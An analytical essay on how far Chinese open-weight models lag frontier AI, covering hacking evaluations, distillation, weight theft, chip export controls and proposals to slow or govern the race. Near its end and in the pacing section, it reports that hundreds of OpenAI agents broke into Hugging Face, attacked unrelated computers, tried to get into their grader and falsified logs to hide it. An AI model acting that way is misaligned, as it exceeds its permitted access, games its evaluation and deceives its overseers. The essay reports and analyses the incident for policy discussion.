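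The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave them 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

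The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, agrees with AISI about hacking but finds a longer lag in general ability (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure, which is for GLM-5.3 and dates from October.

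| Source | Models | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
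| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank after 2025 while Epoch's grew by a month, and the October figure comes from a different set of tests.

The true lag is probably longer than most of these estimates. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain the difference. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this explanation. The model scored 91.4 percent on a public set of science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but only 41.7 percent on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where Opus scored 60.7 percent. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two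 tests cover different skills and the science questions may be too easy to separate the best models.

American companies also use some models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of China's lag for that reason, though the two-month figure is the writer's guess.

Claims that China has caught up with America in AI tend to follow a single impressive release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it ranked above the leading American models at designing web pages. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute estimated the gap at weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

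The British and American testers, however, found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 may have caught up in web design, but a rival can be weeks behind in one skill and many months behind in another. For security, the lag in hacking matters more.

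### Ideas, weights and imitation

Published ideas spread fastest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had their own within months of its release.

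A company can slow the spread of its ideas by publishing less, but it can't hide that a new model works, and researchers talk and change employers. Ord's estimate for the Manhattan Project, that key ideas leak within two months to two years, looks about right for AI too. A rival that has the idea still has to train a new model, which takes perhaps three months. The leader also learns from its rivals, particularly those that publish their work, so copying narrows the gap less than it seems to.

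Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can strip out the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. With GLM-5.2 they would hardly need to, since CAISI found that it refused none of ten requests to develop working attacks. The only effective control comes before release, and that decision is mostly the developer's. The White House has a voluntary review of certain frontier models for hacking risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Commercial interest may do more to limit releases than any rule. Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of keeping their best models closed, though Epoch notes that companies often change their minds about this.

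Theft has the same effect as release, except that only the thief benefits at first. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. It would fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a connection carrying 100 megabytes a second could copy it in under three hours. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Developers can keep the weights on fewer machines, limit who has access and cap how fast data can leave. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures would work against a foreign intelligence service. The company might never learn of a theft, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

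A rival can also learn from a closed model without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models through some 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax.

Distillation, or training one model on the output of another, seems to save a lot of computing power, though not enough to make up for having a tenth as much as the leader. Epoch estimates a several-fold saving, based on patchy evidence. Smaller models also gain less from distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its R1 model, which scored 71.5 percent on a set of difficult science questions. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

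American companies have begun to resist distillation by hiding most of the reasoning that a model produces before its answer and watching for customers who seem to be harvesting data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent.

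Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes resellers in China who provide access to Claude through foreign addresses. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its programming skill, because customers have to see the code and commands that the model runs. A rival can train on those and check the results by running the code. Programming is also the skill a rival would most need for hacking and for automating AI research.

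### The catch-up arithmetic

A rival that can neither steal nor imitate a model can wait until it becomes cheaper to build. Better methods steadily reduce the compute, or computing power, needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose the amount falls f-fold each year, and the rival has one k-th of the compute that the leader used. After t years the rival needs only 1/fᵗ of the original amount, so it can build the model once fᵗ = k, which gives

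t = ln(k) / ln(f)

Estimates of f vary widely. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is about 3, based on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written with support from Google DeepMind, puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and finds somewhat faster progress.

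MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it fits a line over time through the models that each reached that level with less compute than any before. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the writer's judgement of which levels are most informative is 60-fold. The table shows the resulting waits, with 6 as an in-between value.

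| Yearly fall in compute needed (f) | Rival with 1/16 of the compute | Rival with 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

The MIRI analysis forecast about a 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Across that range, a rival with a hundredth of the compute would be anywhere from ten months to more than six and a half years behind. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing which factors matter than for predicting when a rival will catch up.

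Part of the disagreement is about what f should include. A model from 2025 may have needed little compute because its developers trained it on the answers of a stronger model. This does save a follower compute, but only because another developer has already trained the stronger model. The 3-fold figure is closer to what a rival working alone could expect.

The formula also assumes smooth progress. DeepSeek's R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Epoch estimates that R1 was trained with roughly a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. If compute requirements kept falling at that rate, they would fall a thousandfold in a year. But this drop happened because OpenAI had shown that a new method worked, and others quickly found a version that needed less compute.

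The calculation leaves out some factors that would shorten the wait. The rival will probably have more compute over time, and it may be able to copy or distil part of what it needs. Other omitted factors would lengthen the wait. A leading company uses most of its compute for experiments rather than the final training run, and a rival has to repeat some of those experiments. Some improvements also save more compute at larger scale, so a small developer gains less from them.

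The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model, which falls quickly too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. A capability that only a few companies can produce at first can therefore be available to hobbyists about a year later.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

A lag behind the newest model behaves differently. Suppose both the leader and the rival increase their compute g-fold a year and both benefit equally from better methods. What each can achieve then grows as if its compute rose f × g-fold a year, and the rival trails by

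L = ln(k) / ln(f × g)

If f is 3, g is 4 (roughly the recent pace for large training runs) and k is 16, L is about 13 months. The lag stays the same as long as k does. If the leader stopped, the rival would catch up in about 13 months.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also estimated the lead, using data on how ability has risen with compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months through distillation. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to the lag that Epoch measured. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and the match might be partly luck.

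A lead can also be measured by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's, or by how much better the leader's best model is now, and the first measure alone can make the lead look small. Using another index, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points in June, level with an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

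### Chips as a chokepoint

The compute ratio k depends on chips, the part of AI that a government can most easily withhold. Advanced chips are physical goods with few suppliers, like uranium and unlike encryption software. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

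In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the best AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington barred those too. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. American policy on chips has been less steady. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, and then allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. That December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip.

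Some barred chips reached China anyway. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's faster chips. Chinese companies could also rent such chips in other Asian countries without importing any.

The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Data centres in the region reportedly have spare capacity as a result, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases. If these reports are right, the rule has had an effect, and renting had been important to Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware says the lag could reach nine months, partly assuming that the defences against distillation also hold.

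China is looking for substitutes for American chips, much as other countries turned to centrifuges when they could no longer count on American fuel. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Epoch expects China's shortage to continue for two or three years and is much less sure about what follows. The controls on chipmaking equipment may therefore matter more in the long run than the controls on chips, because they limit how quickly Chinese chips can improve.

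It is hard to estimate how long the controls have delayed Chinese companies, because nobody can observe how much compute they would have had otherwise. Lack of money would have held them back anyway. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The formula for L gives a rough estimate of how much the controls could add to the lag. With the same values of f and g, each doubling of k adds a little over three months. If Chinese companies would have had a tenth of the American compute without the controls, in line with their revenue, the controls account for about two months of the lag. If they would have had a quarter, because the Chinese state or large internet companies had paid for more, the controls account for almost seven months. Chinese companies then make up some of this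 lag through distillation.

A lead of several months may matter more in the future than it does now. Epoch points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. This effect is still modest, but if it grows, companies with less compute could fall further behind even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

### Holding back a single model

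Two new models in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Anthropic let partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview before any public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have a similar tool. Epoch's researchers saw a sharp rise in reports of software flaws after Mythos appeared, which suggests people used the time.

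Holding back Mythos Preview did little to keep its hacking ability from Anthropic's closest competitor. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 that same month. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent at exploiting browser flaws and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so ordinary customers could not readily use all of that ability. Still, one company's restraint is effective only until the next company reaches the same point, unless that company holds its model back too.

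The lead over open-weight models lasted longer. In July, three months after Mythos Preview appeared, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3 still could not gain full control of a browser. By October, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which dates from March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The lag in any one skill could be longer.

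Keeping a model private also leaves imitators with nothing to copy. ChinaTalk considers a case in which distillation and similar borrowing put Chinese companies six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American companies kept each model private for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and their true distance from the frontier might hardly change. The delay works only if all the leading American companies wait, and it does not protect a model's weights from theft.

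Defenders can also waste the time that a lead gives them. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but the updates had not yet reached users. Attacking a flaw that someone has just repaired is easier than finding a new one. Faster updates would shorten the period of danger without restricting the model.

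## Competing proposals for when to intervene in the AI race

People who want to make AI safer disagree about how to use a lead of several months, and about whether to act before a dangerous model exists, when one is close, or after rivals have one too. Most of them appeal to nuclear history, but to different parts of it.

### A treaty before superintelligence exists

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, before anyone can build it. A statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed on a safe way to proceed and the public supported it. The signatories included both Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

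Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in Persuasion in June 2026. He thinks governments could monitor a ban today, because advanced AI needs chips from a handful of companies and data centres that use as much power as a small city and are visible in satellite images. But methods and chips keep improving, and he warns that within a few years a builder may need so little equipment that nobody could find it.

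The rate at which AI models catch up gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, but suppose a dangerous system would need a 1,000-megawatt data centre today. If the compute required falls threefold a year, and power falls in proportion, a 12-megawatt site would be enough after four years, and plenty of ordinary data centres are that large. If it falls 16-fold a year, that would take just over a year and a half. The slower rate is probably the better guide under a ban, since developers would have no stronger models to copy.

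Miotti points out that people once called nuclear nonproliferation hopeless too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The comparison is loose, because the number of nuclear states grew during those years and the nonproliferation treaty came after five states had tested nuclear weapons. The ideas in 1949 and 1952 of banning hydrogen bomb tests are a closer match, because they too concerned a weapon that nobody had yet built, and outsiders could have checked compliance from a distance.

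A hydrogen bomb test, however, was a single, unmistakable event. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and developers might reach it through many small improvements, none of which clearly breaks a treaty. Negotiators would have to limit something they could measure, such as the compute used in training, and keep lowering the limit as methods improved. Such a limit would also stop much harmless and profitable work.

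Miotti suggests that treaty members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway. American chip controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by only months, so the members would need much tighter controls. They would also need China to join or give in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

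### Slowing the leading companies

An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", proposed a less drastic step, preparing now in order to slow down later. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the same phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

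Amodei gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first was that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could greatly speed up progress. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's software agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving the same way could take over huge numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

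His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would help where competition law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with China, while continuing to deny it advanced chips.

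Amodei thinks that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. That is more time than the United States could gain alone without losing its lead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction s of normal while its rival carries on. The rival catches up after L / (1 − s) months, and by then the leader has lost exactly L months of progress. A gentle slowdown lasts longer than an abrupt one but gains the same delay. In his second essay, quoted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A year or two would therefore require China to slow down as well, or a longer lead. (The sum is a little too pessimistic, because Chinese companies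 that learn from American models would have less to copy.)

Whether China would slow down depends on what its government thinks is at stake. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from Belgium's KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's results depend on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists.

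A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the second and third of these matter. Two equally advanced countries can each race or pause. A country that races alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which both countries lose C. Otherwise it wins W and the other country loses W. If both race, haste raises the risk to 40 percent, and each is equally likely to win. A country's expected payoff is 0.7W − 0.3C if it races alone, −0.4C if both race, and −0.7W − 0.3C if it pauses while the other races.

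| | W = 20, C = 30 | W = 10, C = 30 | W = 10, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival pauses | 5 | −2 | −23 |
| Pause while the rival pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the rival races | −12 | −12 | −40 |
| Pause while the rival races | −23 | −16 | −37 |
| Best choice | Always race | Do what the rival does | Always pause |

When W is 10 and C is 30, good inspection may be enough, since each country will pause if it can see the other pausing. When W is 20, inspection won't help, because each would race even if it were certain the other had stopped. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a very large W.

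If one country is ahead, it may pause while the other uses the chance to catch up. The New Indian Express thinks Amodei has this case in mind. It objects that in the Leuven model such a race ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that restricting its chips does not make it more afraid. The Chinese press has read the plan as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times as saying that the plan would exclude China from governing AI.

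Checking an agreement would be hard too. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the missile talks of the 1970s. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1972 SALT agreements support this objection, since they left out MIRVs, which satellites could not see.

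Evaluators inside the companies could see much more. The American network for detecting foreign nuclear tests is a more encouraging precedent for them than SALT, because the government ordered it two years before the first foreign test. But the evaluators would cover only companies that let them in. An article on the site AI Frontiers proposes that the United States and China both give auditors full access to their main AI companies. The auditors would learn a rival's methods and perhaps how it guards its weights, so governments might object to them much as Stalin objected to nuclear inspectors.

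### From pledges to a proposed law

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable and outlined a federal law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would assess risks before each new training run as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. The law would also forbid training or using models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

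Anthropic has begun a version of this on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and better protect its weights. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

OpenAI answered within hours. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a movable cap on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove at each level that they can handle the risks before moving to the next. Ability would be measured by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that companies calculate this differently, which makes it a poor basis for a common limit. OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

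Critics of pacing disagree about what is wrong with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are far too low.

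Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic's delay happened, because none of them saw the original date. The newsletter's writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, since its October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus is decent evidence of a delay, but not of its exact length or of what staff did with the time. In proposing a law, Amodei himself concedes that voluntary restraint by one company isn't enough.

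### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that needs no agreement between countries. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that if a country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would be frightened enough to disable its project. If every government understands this, none should attempt to dominate. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

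Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival could start with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to overt cyberattacks or even missile strikes. The case for MAIM is that it relies on what governments would want to do anyway, and that large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

Attacks on reactors and enrichment plants are a better precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction, which its name echoes. MAIM is supposed to stop governments from building something, while mutual assured destruction discouraged them from using weapons they already had. The attacks worked best long before the target was near a bomb, and the attackers often didn't know what to hit.

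A government would find it even harder to recognise the right moment in AI, as Jason Ross Arnold and other critics objected in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one large training run in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence, and that a rival's spies flag 90 percent of the real bids but also 10 percent of ordinary runs. Out of 1,000 runs, they would flag 18 of the 20 real bids and 98 of the 980 ordinary ones. If the rival struck every flagged run, more than five in six strikes would hit an ordinary project.

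Defenders of MAIM can fairly answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since the fear of an attack might be enough to make a developer hold back. Spies inside a company would also learn more than satellites can. But a government that is willing to attack on weak evidence will sometimes start a conflict over a threat that doesn't exist. Destroying a data centre may also gain little time if copies of the model's weights survive elsewhere, as most of Iran's enriched uranium apparently survived the bombing.

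Ideas about nuclear deterrence can also lead to the opposite recommendation. In a review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology, Hatz cites work by Baum and colleagues suggesting that rivals could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. This threat would protect the data centres that MAIM leaves open to attack.

Runaway AI agents make sabotage threats riskier. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. This would be harder under MAIM, because each government would already expect deliberate attacks of that kind.

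### Waiting for mutual vulnerability

In 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND research institute drew a less hopeful lesson from nuclear history. By Hatz's account, they think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping further spread. They therefore consider a broad AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and how restraint would benefit them all.

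This fits the nuclear record fairly well. Stalin had no reason to accept terms that left the Americans ahead, and Nuti thinks that Soviet missiles able to reach American cities changed Washington's attitude to sharing weapons with its allies. But the superpowers did not have to be equally vulnerable to reach an agreement. The United States still had many more missiles when they signed the test ban in 1963. Their common interest in keeping West Germany non-nuclear also had little to do with how their arsenals compared.

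Waiting until rivals are equal could itself be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, built a model that combines features of arms races and patent races. They find that the race is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. If so, the worst period would come just before rivals became ready to agree. They also find that spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

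Analysts disagree about whether the present American lead helps or hinders talks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, since Chan is explaining why the two governments talk at all, while McGuire is explaining why they agree on so little.

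A shared fear of accidents or criminals might bring governments together sooner than fear of each other. But Jeffrey Ding, who studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, found that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

### Using the interval to build defences

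Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading is the wrong response to misuse. She reasoned that as a given model gets cheaper to build, governments would have to control more and more people, with increasingly intrusive surveillance. She proposed using the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to make society harder to harm. This means repairing software to protect it from hacking. It could also mean checking orders for synthetic DNA and preparing to make vaccines quickly in case of biological attacks.

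Toner's plan works without Chinese cooperation and doesn't depend on anyone recognising superintelligence. It is also consistent with the history of encryption controls, which inconvenienced honest users and barely slowed anyone else. Anthropic's decision to let defenders use Mythos Preview first was a practical trial of the idea and seems to have led to many repairs.

The buffers are short because open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four to eight months. That is enough time to repair many programs, but probably not to build vaccine factories or replace old hospital computers. Slower spread would give defenders more time, so chip controls and Toner's proposal can work together. Buffers also offer no protection when the danger starts with the leading developer, as in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

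### Whether nuclear history misleads

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think governments shouldn't base AI policy on nuclear history at all. They give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while the atom's most important political use is in weapons. Second, suppliers can't withhold any input to AI as effectively as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, because a few firms dominate chipmaking only temporarily and software can be copied without limit. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

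They recommend working through bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They think export controls give a government time, which it must then use. They concede that superintelligence could change their third point if it gave whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

Their argument is strongest against a general attempt to keep AI from spreading, because ordinary users would lose so much, and weaker against limits on a few specific abilities, such as designing biological weapons. The contrast between nuclear and AI inputs is also less sharp than they suggest. Fissile material became much harder to withhold after the centrifuge, so nuclear suppliers' control over it was also temporary, although it lasted for decades.

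Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about how comparing AI to nuclear weapons affects American policy. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the government instead needs time to deal with the threats. She does find the comparison useful as a warning that the heads of AI companies make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, just as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone.

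Even here AI differs from nuclear weapons, because a company releases a model to the public and the harm comes later from what others do with it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", which says that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a powerful general tool that anyone can use and improve.

Hatz draws on her review of 43 studies to answer this kind of criticism. She finds that most of the studies don't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. Some researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how rivals behave, or look for policies that failed. They also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Others use the past to make radical ideas easier to discuss. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control because American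 officials once took it seriously.

This is a good defence of careful comparison, but Hatz selected studies that drew recommendations from the nuclear case, and their authors were likely to find the comparison useful. The defence also doesn't answer Gibbons's complaint about officials who take from nuclear history only the idea of being first.

### What governments did in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have so far chosen talks and voluntary commitments, along with tighter American controls on chips.

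| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to new talks on AI safety | Talks |
| By June | American executive order on reviewing models before release | Voluntary |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreed, with few details |
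| 29 September | Six American companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| October | Trump creates a "Super Intelligence Force" | Government task force |
| November | New American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips | Binding |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions | Unwritten |

Within days of Amodei's first essay, Trump refused to slow AI down. He called fear of AI a "hoax", and CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* that he thought a "SMART PRESIDENT" was all the country needed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the US could lose if it regulates. Congress was too divided to act without him.

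He was less opposed to other kinds of oversight. Two weeks later he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies accepted deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January, each should have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on whether it is complying with the accord. These measures don't limit how capable the models may become.

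The agreement with China has even less substance. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced, in nearly the same words, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The news site Arab48 noted that the White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

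Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never take major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Chinese state media reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which is at least compatible with Bessent's account. In 2024 Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement but specifies them less clearly.

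Trump's own position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That same week he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face as a trigger

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in and falsified logs to hide it. They also attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to get into the program grading them. Soon afterwards, people talked about controlling AI more than ever before, much as they had talked about controlling the atom in 1945. The heads of the main companies said they wanted to slow down, and in November a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

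Hiroshima changed official policy far more than the break-in has. Within a year, it had led to both the American plan for international control and Stalin's crash programme. Five months after the break-in, neither the United States nor China has proposed anything so radical. The break-in did not start a competition either, because the two countries were already racing.

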